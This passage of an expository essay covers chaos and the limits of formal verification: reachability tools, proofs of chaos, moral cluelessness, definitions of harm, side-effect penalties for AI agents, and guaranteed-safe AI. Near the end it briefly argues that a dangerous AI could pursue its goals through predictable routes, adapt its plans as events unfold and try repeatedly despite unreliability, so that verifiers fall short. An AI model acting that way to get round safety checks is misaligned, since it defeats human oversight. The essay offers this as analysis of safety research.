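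All of these guarantees also assume that the equations are right. The bounds can allow for an uncertain constant. If r is between 27 and 29, for example, ⟨Z⟩ is at most 28. *Optimal time averages in non-autonomous nonlinear dynamical systems* (2020) extends the bounds on averages to systems whose equations change over time. But a process missing from the equations can invalidate the proof. Lorenz's three equations leave out most of a real fluid's motion, so the ball limits only the model's three variables.

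Engineers can treat a missing process as a disturbance if they know how large it can be. Suppose an unknown push changes the Lorenz state at a rate of up to D units per time unit, in any direction. The push adds at most 2D√W to dW/dt, so trajectories end within a distance

$$R=\frac{D}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{D^2}{4}+1540.5}$$

of the centre. With D = 5, R is 41.8, which still rules out Z above 80 in the long run. With D = 10, R is 44.6, and the proof no longer excludes it. If the push has no known limit, neither does R. Prajna and Jadbabaie's barrier certificates likewise require either a set that contains every possible disturbance or a limit on its accumulated effect.

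Random noise often has no maximum size, in which case a certificate can limit only the probability of harm. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method in this way. If B is never negative, is at least 1 throughout the unsafe region and never rises on average, the probability of ever reaching that region is at most the starting value of B. A system that noise keeps pushing in every direction will usually reach the unsafe region eventually, so no such function can give a useful bound for all time. A weaker condition lets B rise on average by up to c per time unit, which limits the probability of harm within time T to B(x(0)) + cT. If B starts at 0.01 and c is 10⁻⁶, the risk is at most 1.1% over 1,000 time units, but after about a million the bound exceeds 99% and is practically useless.

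## Verified computation of all reachable states

Using a barrier certificate requires finding a suitable function. Reachability analysis avoids this search by following every possible trajectory at once. A computer starts with all the states a system might be in and moves the whole set forward in time. It can rarely calculate the reachable set exactly, so it calculates an enclosure, a region that provably contains the reachable set. If the enclosure never touches the unsafe states, the system is safe for the period covered.

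### Calculating with intervals

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. For sums and differences,

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d],\qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

The product of two intervals [a, b] and [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. The computer rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the interval always contains the true value despite rounding errors.

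*A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem* (2025) notes that all verified methods for differential equations seem to alternate between two steps. Typically, the first finds a rough region that no trajectory can leave during a short time step, and the second narrows down where the trajectories end up.

Take dx/dt = x², with x between 1 and 1.1 at the start and a time step of 0.1. Guess that x stays between 1 and 1.3. Its rate of change is then at most 1.69, so it can rise by at most 0.169, to 1.269. This is below 1.3, which proves the guess. The second step uses a Taylor expansion,

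$$x(0.1)=x_0+0.1\,x_0^2+0.01\,\xi^3,$$

where ξ is some value between 1 and 1.3. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 1.110 to 1.243. The exact range is 1.111 to 1.236.

Repeating such steps can make the enclosure far too wide. One reason is that interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x is between 1 and 2, it gives x − x as [−1, 1] instead of 0.

### A square that only turns

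A second problem appears even in systems without chaos, such as a frictionless weight on a spring (d²x/dt² = −x). On a plot of velocity against position, every state moves around a circle at the same rate, so any set of starting states rotates without changing shape.

An interval for the position and one for the velocity together form an upright square. When the square has turned 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The calculation continues from this box, which includes states the system cannot reach. After eight such steps, the weight has completed one full cycle and the true set is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

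Shorter time steps make matters worse. A turn by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. With n equal steps in a full turn, the total factor is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}+\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{n}\;\to\; e^{2\pi}\approx 535 .$$

If a rotating set of states is enclosed in a new axis-aligned box at each step, one full turn widens the box by a factor of 16 when computed in eight steps and about 366 when computed in a hundred. In the limit of very short steps, ten turns widen it by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁷. Ramon Moore, a pioneer of interval arithmetic, identified this problem, known as the wrapping effect.

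### Remedies and their costs

Rudolf Lohner's remedy is to let the coordinate axes move with the set. *High-order Lohner-type algorithm for rigorous computation of Poincaré maps* (2022) writes the set as

$$X=x_0+C\,r+E,$$

where x₀ is its centre, C a matrix, r a box and E a small region for the errors of each step. For the weight on a spring, C rotates and the box r never grows. If one direction stretches much more than the others, the columns of C become almost parallel. Lohner's method then switches to new axes at right angles to each other. According to *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, experts consider this the best way to control wrapping, but nobody has studied how its cost grows. The shape C r also has flat sides, whereas a nonlinear system bends sets, so E must cover the difference.

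Taylor models, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed, can follow curved sets. They describe the state as a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval for everything the polynomial leaves out. Subtracting x from itself now gives exactly 0, because the polynomials cancel. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) reports that Taylor models almost eliminate wrapping and can carry large starting sets over long periods, with uses from the solar system to particle beams. The cost is the number of coefficients. A general polynomial of degree d in n variables has

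$$\binom{n+d}{d}$$

of them. At degree 10, that is 286 for three variables but 646,646 for twelve, and each variable of the state needs its own polynomial.

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments:

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_i a_i g_i \;:\; -1\le a_i\le 1\Big\}.$$

Rotating or stretching a zonotope only requires applying the same operation to c and to each segment gᵢ, which causes no wrapping. But every time step adds segments to cover new errors. The software therefore limits the number of segments per dimension, called the zonotope order, and replaces the least important ones with a box. Each replacement reintroduces a little wrapping.

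A computer can also split the starting set and follow each piece separately. Halving a piece's width cuts the error from curvature to about a quarter, so smaller pieces give a tighter enclosure. But halving the set once in each of twelve directions produces 4,096 pieces.

### Stretching that no method removes

All these methods reduce overestimation, but in a chaotic system the true reachable set grows too. At the average growth rate of 0.906 per time unit in Lorenz's three equations, a box one millionth of a unit wide becomes about 1 unit wide after 15 time units. To keep every piece below that width for 25 time units, the computer has to start with pieces e^(0.906 × 10), or roughly 8,600, times narrower in the stretching direction, so it needs about 8,600 times as many. Reaching 35 time units would require about 74 million times as many pieces as reaching 15.

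Even this is optimistic, because an enclosure has to cover the fastest growth anywhere in the set, and growth near the state of rest is thirteen times the average rate.

Once the true set of reachable states has spread over the whole attractor, even a perfect enclosure shows little more than that the state is somewhere on the attractor. Higher numerical precision helps only if the starting state is a single, exactly known point.

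Ordinary simulations help distinguish real stretching from overestimation. If trajectories simulated from points throughout the starting set stay close together while the enclosure becomes very wide, overestimation is the likely cause of the width.

### What current tools can verify

Developers compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition without rankings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six tools on seven nonlinear problems. Four of them (Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach) move enclosures forward in time, and the table gives their run times.

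| Problem | Variables | Time covered | Run time in seconds | Tools that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 2 | 3.64 units | 1.6–81 | 4 |
| Chemical reaction, hardest version | 3 | 40 seconds | 217–6,432 | 4 |
| Spacecraft approaching a station | 4 | 200 minutes | 37–141 | 3 |
| Two coupled oscillators | 5 | 7 units | 0.4–1,028 | 3 |
| Enzyme reactions, largest starting set | 7 | 20 units | 0.9–1,820 | 4 |
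| Car following a planned path | 10 | one manoeuvre | 32–573 | 3 |
| Power grid after a fault | 15, plus 27 fixed by algebraic equations | 5 seconds | 299 | 1 |

Geretti and colleagues do not describe any of these systems as chaotic, and several naturally pull trajectories together. The enzyme system, for example, settles to a resting state. One of its variables started with a range of 0.2 and ended with a computed range of 0.031 in JuliaReach but 2.07 in DynIbex, even though DynIbex had split the starting set into 64 pieces. JuliaReach's enclosure contains the true set, so DynIbex's final range was at least 66 times too wide. The coupled oscillators settle into a regular cycle, but CORA still needed 13 pieces and two artificial boundaries to stop its enclosure from growing uncontrollably.

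The run times also don't reflect differences in what the tools proved. In the car problem, JuliaReach treated disturbances as unknown but constant, although the problem allows them to vary. Its 32-second proof therefore covers fewer situations than CORA's, which took 152 seconds. The problem assumes that the car measures its position to within 2 mm.

The other two tools avoid time steps. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, proved in 0.2 seconds that the total of the three chemical concentrations never changes, whatever the reaction rates. PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates, took 4.4 seconds to prove that the enzyme system is safe for all time. For the oscillators, its certificate held only to within a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁷, which falls slightly short of a proof.

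Much of the recent progress has come from better software and settings. JuliaReach took 3,810 seconds to solve the hardest chemical problem in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025), and 217 seconds a year later. Linear systems are far easier because they do not bend sets of states. *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics* (Althoff, 2026) includes a vibrating beam with 200 to 2,000 variables.

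### Systems steered by neural networks

A controller can counteract stretching by steering nearby states back together. But if the controller is a neural network, the enclosure has to pass through the network at every control step, and each pass can add overestimation. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems they control have up to 12 variables.

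On one of the easiest problems, all four tools took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to prove that a car with automatic cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. A quadrotor drone with 12 variables was much harder. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches the right height and stays there for the rest of the five-second test. CROWN-Reach, which extends a successful program for checking neural networks, had to split the problem into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each uncertain direction.

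A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, is a standard example of chaos when it swings freely. When a neural network controlled both joints, JuliaReach took 14 minutes with 72 pieces to verify one second of motion. CROWN-Reach took 67 seconds with 225 pieces, and CORA could not establish whether the system was safe.

Many short control steps also make verification harder. In one problem, a network balances a pole on a cart and adjusts its control 50 times a second for ten seconds. Only CORA verified this system, and only after shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original set's volume.

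No tool fully verified a docking spacecraft over 40 seconds. Overestimation of the reachable states seems to be at least part of the problem, because CORA's enclosure exploded while simulated trajectories appeared stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit that the spacecraft must obey, but the size of an enclosure does not depend on the limit being checked.

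The way a network is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, researchers trained one network in the standard way and another on whole sets of possible states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. Designing controllers to be easy to verify may therefore help as much as improving the verification software.

A proof also depends on how the model represents the controller. Three tools proved that a network updating its output every 0.05 seconds keeps a single pendulum within its limits. The fourth, immrax, assumes continuous control, and under that assumption the pendulum exceeds the limits with the same network.

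### Proving that a system is chaotic

Chaos limits how long an enclosure stays useful, but mathematicians have used short enclosures to prove facts about chaotic systems that hold for all time. They choose a surface that trajectories keep crossing and study the return map, which takes each crossing point to the next. Each enclosure then has to stay useful only until the next crossing, and errors do not accumulate across crossings. If every point in a region of the surface returns to that region, trajectories that start there will keep returning forever.

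A cone condition extends this approach to the growth of errors. Suppose that, throughout the region, the return map changes a very small difference (u, v) between two trajectories by a matrix with entries in these ranges:

$$\begin{pmatrix}[1.9,\,2.1]&[-0.1,\,0.1]\\ [-0.1,\,0.1]&[0.2,\,0.4]\end{pmatrix}.$$

Differences with |v| ≤ |u| form a cone around the u direction. After one return, u is at least 1.8 times its old size, and the new v is at most 0.5 times the size of the old u. The difference is therefore still in the cone, and the same limits apply at the next return. After n returns, u has grown by a factor of at least 1.8ⁿ, so knowing each entry only to within 0.1 was enough to prove exponential growth for all time.

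Tucker's 1999 proof that the Lorenz attractor exists used this method. He covered the relevant part of the plane Z = 27 with small rectangles and had a computer enclose where each rectangle would land at its next crossing. All of them landed inside the covered region, and the computed derivatives satisfied a cone condition, with small differences between trajectories growing. Trajectories that pass close to the state of rest can take arbitrarily long to return, so for these Tucker replaced time steps with formulas that approximate the motion near that state, with proven limits on their error.

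Computer-assisted proofs before Tucker's, several of them cited in *Rigorous Numerics for Partial Differential Equations*, had shown that the Lorenz equations have chaotic trajectories. Tucker showed that typical trajectories starting near the attractor are chaotic. *CAPD::DynSys* (2020) describes software for such proofs and cites proofs about several other systems, including a simplified version of Poincaré's three-body problem.

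Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2017), in *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line*, proved that chaos exists in an equation for flame fronts and chemical waves:

$$u_t=-\nu u_{xxxx}-u_{xx}+(u^2)_x,\qquad \nu=0.1212 .$$

Its state is a whole curve u(x), which Wilczak and Zgliczyński wrote as an infinite sum of sine waves. By itself, the kth wave grows at the rate k²(1 − νk²), which is positive for the first two waves and negative for all the others. For the sixteenth, it is about −7,700. They could therefore calculate an interval for the amplitude of each of the first 15 waves and bound the rest by S/1.5ᵏ, which shrinks as k increases. If one of these remaining waves reaches its bound, the strong damping pushes it back inside.

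Their proof starts from two repeating solutions they had found by ordinary simulation. They proved that for any infinite sequence of 1s and 2s, some solution passes near the first and second repeating solutions in the order the sequence gives. If the sequence repeats, a matching solution repeats too.

The argument extends a fact about continuous rules in one variable. If such a rule stretches an interval so that the image covers the whole interval, some point in the interval must map to itself. Wilczak and Zgliczyński built 24 small sets, each with one stretching direction, around the two solutions and along paths between them. A computer verified 26 cases in which the image of one set stretches completely across the next. These cases can follow one another in any order the sequence requires. No single enclosure had to last for more than six crossings.

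Stretching even made the proof easier. Near the first repeating solution, each return stretches differences by a factor of 1.77, and two returns by about 3.1. Wilczak and Zgliczyński followed two or more returns at a time, which made each image extend further past its target, so the proof could tolerate more overestimation.

Their theorem is weaker than Tucker's because it proves only that chaotic solutions exist, while simulations suggest that typical solutions are chaotic at this value of ν. Wilczak and Zgliczyński expect the method to work for other equations that strongly damp fine detail, and they explain how to adapt the bound on the remaining waves for the Navier–Stokes equations. A turbulent atmosphere would still be far too large for the method, because a single cubic kilometre needs about 10²⁰ grid points, compared with 15 waves here.

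## Assigning responsibility for harm when every action changes the distant future

A drive to the shop stirs the air and delays other drivers by a few seconds. If such differences keep growing through sensitive dependence, different storms form a month or two later and hit different towns. Lawyers call an act a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, almost every act causes some later disaster and prevents another.

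Even if an act does not change the weather, it can change who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out in *The Paralysis Argument* that a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. An act that delays enough people will therefore probably lead to the birth of a different person, and everything that person does will depend on the act. American drivers have three or four accidents in a lifetime on average, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal. At those rates, every hundred of these new people who become drivers will have about one fatal accident between them.

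### Effects that cancel in expectation

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used the distant effects of our actions to attack consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's example of a bandit in southern Germany around 100 BC who spares a pregnant woman, an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) start the argument from the premise that the foreseeable consequences of most important acts are a tiny part of their total consequences. If consequentialism is true, we can therefore hardly ever tell whether an act is right, and we cannot even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly. The argument concludes that consequentialism must be false, because we clearly can tell whether Hitler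 acted wrongly.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees that remote effects neither fade away nor cancel out. The size of the sum of n independent gains and losses typically grows in proportion to √n. Suppose helping an old lady across the road does one unit of good, and 10,000 later effects each add or subtract one unit at random. Those effects will typically sum to around 100 units in either direction, so helping has only about a 50.4% chance of turning out better overall.

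The expected value of helping is still one unit higher. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. Greaves concludes that these remote effects do not change the difference in expected value, and calls such cases simple cluelessness.

Lenman had objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can contradict itself. For a book of unknown colour, it gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that we can safely apply it to precisely matching stories. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*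 (2004) argues that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that practical reasoning is impossible without it.

For weather, the assumption that a small action is as likely to prevent a distant harm as to cause one has better support than the principle of indifference. Paired simulations that start almost identically eventually lose all resemblance but keep the same long-run statistics, so the equal probabilities are an experimental result, at least in the model.

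Shiller reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that some events happen by genuine chance. Each act then leaves open an enormous set of possible futures. Shiller argues that the sets left open by two everyday acts resemble two large random samples from the same population, so the probability of an event such as a genocide in the next century is almost the same after either act. Similarly, placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle doesn't change the odds of drawing any card afterwards. The argument works only if the fundamental laws of nature include randomness, and Shiller accepts that nobody knows whether they do.

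Other remote effects do not come in matching pairs. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, because the arguments differ in kind and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. The principle of indifference doesn't help, because inconclusive arguments on both sides do not make two outcomes equally likely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and holds that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

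Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, distinguishes effects by how easily the causal link breaks. The link between a light switch and a lamp is robust because the switch works in almost any weather. The link between helping an old lady on the road and a particular birth is fragile because it depends on countless other details being exactly right, and every other person on the road that day is as much a cause of the birth as the helper. Holding people responsible for fragile effects would make everyone responsible for nearly everything. Robust effects can be studied. For example, GiveWell, which evaluates charities, checked whether bednets breed resistant mosquitoes or damage local markets, and judged that such harms were unlikely to outweigh the benefits. Friederich would ignore the possibility that a rescued child becomes a brutal military leader, because that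 effect is fragile.

Friederich concedes that the match is imperfect. A traveller heading for a harbour who reaches an unmarked fork has no reason to prefer either road, so the cluelessness is simple, but the link between the choice and reaching the harbour is robust.

### When doing harm counts for more than allowing it

Many people reject consequentialism because they think that harming someone is worse than allowing a similar harm, and that avoiding harm matters more than providing an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that remote effects are an even bigger problem for people who hold these views.

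Suppose a drive to the shop will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others, and that causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life. The drive then scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If the driver stays home, just as many people may die or survive, but the driver merely allows this. If deaths and rescues that someone merely allows count equally, staying home scores zero. The benefit of a shopping trip is too small to make up the difference, so the driver should do as little as possible for the rest of their life. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this absurd. They conclude that people who hold the usual view of harm must either revise it or accept a far more demanding morality.

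"The Paralysis Argument" compares ordinary life to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and the roller gets a dollar either way. People who think harm counts for more than benefit should refuse to roll.

MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory "a red herring" here. They note that sensitive dependence also occurs in systems that are not chaotic, and that attractors keep the large-scale behaviour of chaotic systems orderly. They are right that the argument doesn't need chaos, because a few seconds' delay is enough to change who is born. Their point about attractors is less relevant. The number of hurricanes per century may stay the same while a car trip changes which towns they destroy, and a duty not to harm is owed to the particular people in those towns.

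A rule that limits responsibility by ignoring every consequence below some probability threshold would permit clearly wrong acts, such as pressing a button for a small benefit when it has a chance just below the threshold of killing a million people. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that responsibility does not simply end where someone else's free choice begins, since selling weapons to a murderous dictator is wrong even though the dictator decides to use them. They also argue that a long and obscure causal chain does not remove responsibility, since pressing a button that starts an unknown machine and kills a spectator is still killing.

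MacAskill and Mogensen are less certain about what counts as doing. Someone who falls onto another person in an earthquake and suffocates them by lying still has done more than allow a death. Staying at home also leads to one particular future that would not otherwise have happened. They think inactivity normally counts as allowing, but are not totally confident that the argument recommends immobility.

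Given what chaos does to probabilities, the most promising reply is that the drive is fair to everyone in advance, because it makes nobody's prospects worse and the driver's slightly better. MacAskill and Mogensen respond with the example of a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients. They think buying the ambulance would be wrong, even though it would improve the prospects of everyone in town.

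However, the ambulance and the dice both create a new way of being killed, while the remote effects of a drive do not make any kind of death more likely. A duty that covered only acts that make some kind of harm more likely would forbid the ambulance and the dice but allow the drive, apart from its ordinary risks to other road users. This would depart from the usual view that any act that is a but-for cause of a death counts as doing harm.

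MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way out, which is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The possible benefits are then as large as the remote harms. Both acknowledge that such a life is extremely demanding. Friederich adds that these efforts can backfire in robust ways that are hard to weigh. For instance, research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight might weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions.

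### A hurricane under two definitions of harm

A machine meant to avoid harm needs a definition of harm that it can compute. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a rule against harming humans would require formal definitions of both harm and causation.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts an act as harming someone if it leaves that person below a default level of well-being, and if the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one. The paper's definition of causation includes every but-for cause and some causes that had a backup which would have produced the same result.

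Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, compare the act with a default action. If U is the person's well-being after the act and U₀ what it would have been after the default action, the harm is

$$h=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;U_0-U)\;\big|\;\text{what actually happened}\big].$$

Their agent maximises expected well-being minus λ times the expected harm, where λ sets how strongly it avoids harm.

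Suppose a house has a 1% chance of being destroyed by a hurricane next year, whether or not a stranger drives to the shop today. The owner's well-being will be 1 if the house survives and 0 if it does not. A hurricane then destroys the house, and a perfect simulation shows that the storm would have missed if the stranger had stayed at home. If the default level of well-being is 1, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that the drive harmed the owner. If the default action is staying at home, Richens and colleagues' definition gives a harm of 1.

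Nobody could run that simulation before the drive. By next year, the weather with the drive and the weather without it are practically independent, so the expected harm is the probability that the house is destroyed in the first case and survives in the second:

$$0.01\times0.99=0.0099 .$$

The expected benefit is also 0.0099, because the drive is equally likely to save the house. Without chaos, the storm would hit the same houses either way, and both figures would be zero. Chaos therefore creates expected harm while leaving every house's risk unchanged. Across a million such houses, the drive would be expected to destroy 9,900 and save 9,900. Any noticeable λ then outweighs the value of the shopping, so the agent stays at home, as in the paralysis argument.

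Making driving the default action would penalise staying at home instead. Beckers and colleagues' definition needs no default action, but someone must still choose the default level of well-being and the variables in the causal model. If the model had no link between cars and hurricanes, the result would be no harm.

### Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes

The trouble comes from comparing individual outcomes before averaging. Averaging first gives a smaller or equal difference:

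$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[U]-\mathbb{E}[U_0]\,\big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,U-U_0\,\big| .$$

For the house, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.0198.

Climate scientists also compare probabilities when they study the causes of extreme weather. They estimate the probability P₁ of an event in today's climate and its probability P₀ in a climate without human emissions, using observations and model runs. The fraction of attributable risk is

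$$\text{FAR}=1-\frac{P_0}{P_1}.$$

If emissions raise the yearly probability of a heatwave from 1% to 4%, the attributable fraction is 0.75. Under the but-for test, if the climates with and without emissions have independent weather, there is a 99% chance that a heatwave this year would not have happened this year without the emissions. But that figure would also be 99% if emissions had no effect and both probabilities were 1%, while the attributable fraction would correctly be zero.

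*Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (Stott, Stone and Allen, 2004) concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a heatwave, an attributable fraction of at least 0.5. More recent work assigns shares to individual companies. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille and colleagues, 2025) analysed 213 heatwaves and 180 large producers of fossil fuels and cement. It found that climate change had made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times more likely in 2010–2019 (fractions of 0.95 and 0.995). Between 16 and 53 of the heatwaves, depending on the producer, would have been virtually impossible in the preindustrial climate but became possible through that producer's emissions alone.

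*Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) extended the causal chain to economic losses. It estimated that emissions linked to Chevron caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020. The range is wide because each step in the chain adds uncertainty.

A common objection is that an attributable fraction cannot show with certainty whether a particular event would have happened anyway. With a fraction of 0.75, about three in four such heatwaves are extra, but nobody can tell which ones. This matters in civil courts, which usually ask whether something was more likely than not the cause of a harm. In cases about toxic substances, some US courts have taken a doubled risk (a fraction of 0.5) as the threshold. Under that rule, every victim would get full compensation if the fraction were 0.75 and nothing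 if it were 0.4. Paying each victim a share of the loss equal to the fraction would avoid this jump. The objection weakens when P₀ is close to zero, because almost every such event is then extra.

Courts also limit responsibility by asking what a person could have foreseen. In the New York case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and dislodged his package, which contained fireworks. According to the court, the explosion knocked over scales at the other end of the platform, injuring Helen Palsgraf. She lost because the guards could not have foreseen any danger to her. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, the Privy Council in London limited liability for negligence to the kinds of damage a reasonable person could foresee.

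By this standard, a driver is not liable for a hurricane that the car's wake helped to steer. The car's emissions differ because they foreseeably make heatwaves more likely, though by a minute amount. Large emitters are a harder case. In May 2025, a German appeal court in Hamm accepted that they could in principle be liable for climate damage abroad, but dismissed a Peruvian farmer's claim against the energy company RWE because the flood risk to his house was too low.

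### Side-effect penalties for AI agents

Some AI researchers want to penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. They have to choose a baseline, the situation against which they measure the agent's effects. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) examined three baselines in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*.

| Baseline | Problem |
|---|---|
| The state when the agent started | The agent has a reason to stop changes it did not cause, such as a person eating a meal |
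| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | After rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, the agent has a reason to put it back |
| What would happen if the agent did nothing from this step on | The agent has no reason to undo the effects of its earlier acts |

Comparing exact states with either inaction baseline would penalise almost any act in a chaotic world. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the expected values of many large-scale features of the world with and without the agent. An unpredictable change in next year's storms then adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how many states the agent makes harder to reach. This works in small test worlds, but in the atmosphere it would require grouping similar states, since the exact state never recurs.

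Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, penalised changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In its simplest form, the penalty for action a in state s is

$$\sum_i\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big| ,$$

where Qᵢ is the expected future reward for goal i and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Breaking a machine lowers the agent's ability to achieve any goal that needs the machine, so it incurs a penalty. A remote chaotic effect leaves the expected rewards the same and incurs none.

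A penalty based on expected values also misses some real harms. Suppose an agent could obtain a reward of 10 for some goal, and a gamble would change this to 20 or 0 with equal probability. The expected reward is still 10, so the gamble incurs no penalty. If the agent loses, the next step's baseline already includes the loss, so the loss isn't penalized then either. Similarly, if a penalty tracks only a town's average income, an agent could ruin one family and enrich another without penalty.

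An inaction baseline also doesn't penalise an agent for failing to prevent a disaster it didn't cause. The agent calculates the penalty from its own predictions, so a poor model can make a harmful act look harmless. For example, an agent that doesn't know a chemical causes cancer would treat later cases as bad luck, although a better model would have predicted them.

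## Safety claims limited to predictable quantities

An agent that penalises its own side effects can avoid them only as well as it can predict them. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose guaranteed-safe AI, in which an AI system is checked against a separate model that people can inspect. This world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

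The guarantee is only as good as the world model, which must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, level 3 is a causal model fully audited by human experts, and level 4 would be a model formally verified to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.

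A sound abstraction groups detailed states into coarse ones. If the physical laws allow a system to move from a state in one group to a state in another, the coarse model must allow that move. It may also allow moves that never happen. So anything impossible in the coarse model is impossible in reality, as long as those laws are right.

A sound model cannot recover details lost to chaos. For example, the doubling rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If we divide this range into 1,024 equal cells, a number in one cell can land in either of two cells after one step, any of four after two, and any of the 1,024 after ten. From then on, the model can be used to prove only that the number lies between 0 and 1.

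Dalrymple and colleagues expect models of this kind to need an enormous amount of computation. They also point out that a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to measure.

### The objection from chaos and three replies

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection themselves. The world may be so complex, because of chaos or for other reasons, that nobody could build an accurate enough model even in principle. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

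$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

If the chance of error per step is 0.1%, the proof supports no more than about 37% confidence after 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance of harm may be lower than 63%, because a system can be safe even if the model is wrong. For 99% confidence over the same 1,000 steps, the chance of error per step would have to be about 0.001%. An AI that makes one decision a minute for a year takes about 526,000 steps, so 99% confidence would require a chance of error per step of about 2 in 100 million.

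The formula also requires that the chance of an error stays below ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, errors at different steps could all occur in different possible futures, so the guaranteed confidence is only 1 − nε, which is zero in the first example.

Chaos limits which predictions can have a small ε. A model that predicts the exact weather three weeks ahead will almost certainly be wrong, so its ε is close to 1. A model that gives only a range or a probability can stay right for much longer. The reply therefore works only for specifications about quantities that remain predictable. Testers also have to measure ε. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.001%, they need about 300,000 independent steps without an error, in conditions like those the system will face.

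Another reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI carrying out complicated plans very reliably. They reason that an AI could do this only if the world were predictable enough to model accurately.

This is partly right, since a plan that works reliably cannot depend on a chain of chaotic accidents. But the attacker's task is easier than the verifier's, because the attacker needs only one predictable route to its goal, while the verifier has to rule out every route. The attacker can also adjust as events unfold, so it needs only short forecasts. And an AI can be dangerous without being reliable. If each of ten independent attempts has a 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. Even if an accurate model must exist, it may exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read.

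Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. They are right, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but some strategies need far weaker assumptions than others. Showing that an AI cannot send commands to a power grid requires a model of the connection, while showing that its commands are harmless requires a model of the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues give a good reason to state assumptions openly, but they don't show that anyone can build the models that the more ambitious guarantees need.

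### Would chaos limit a superintelligence?

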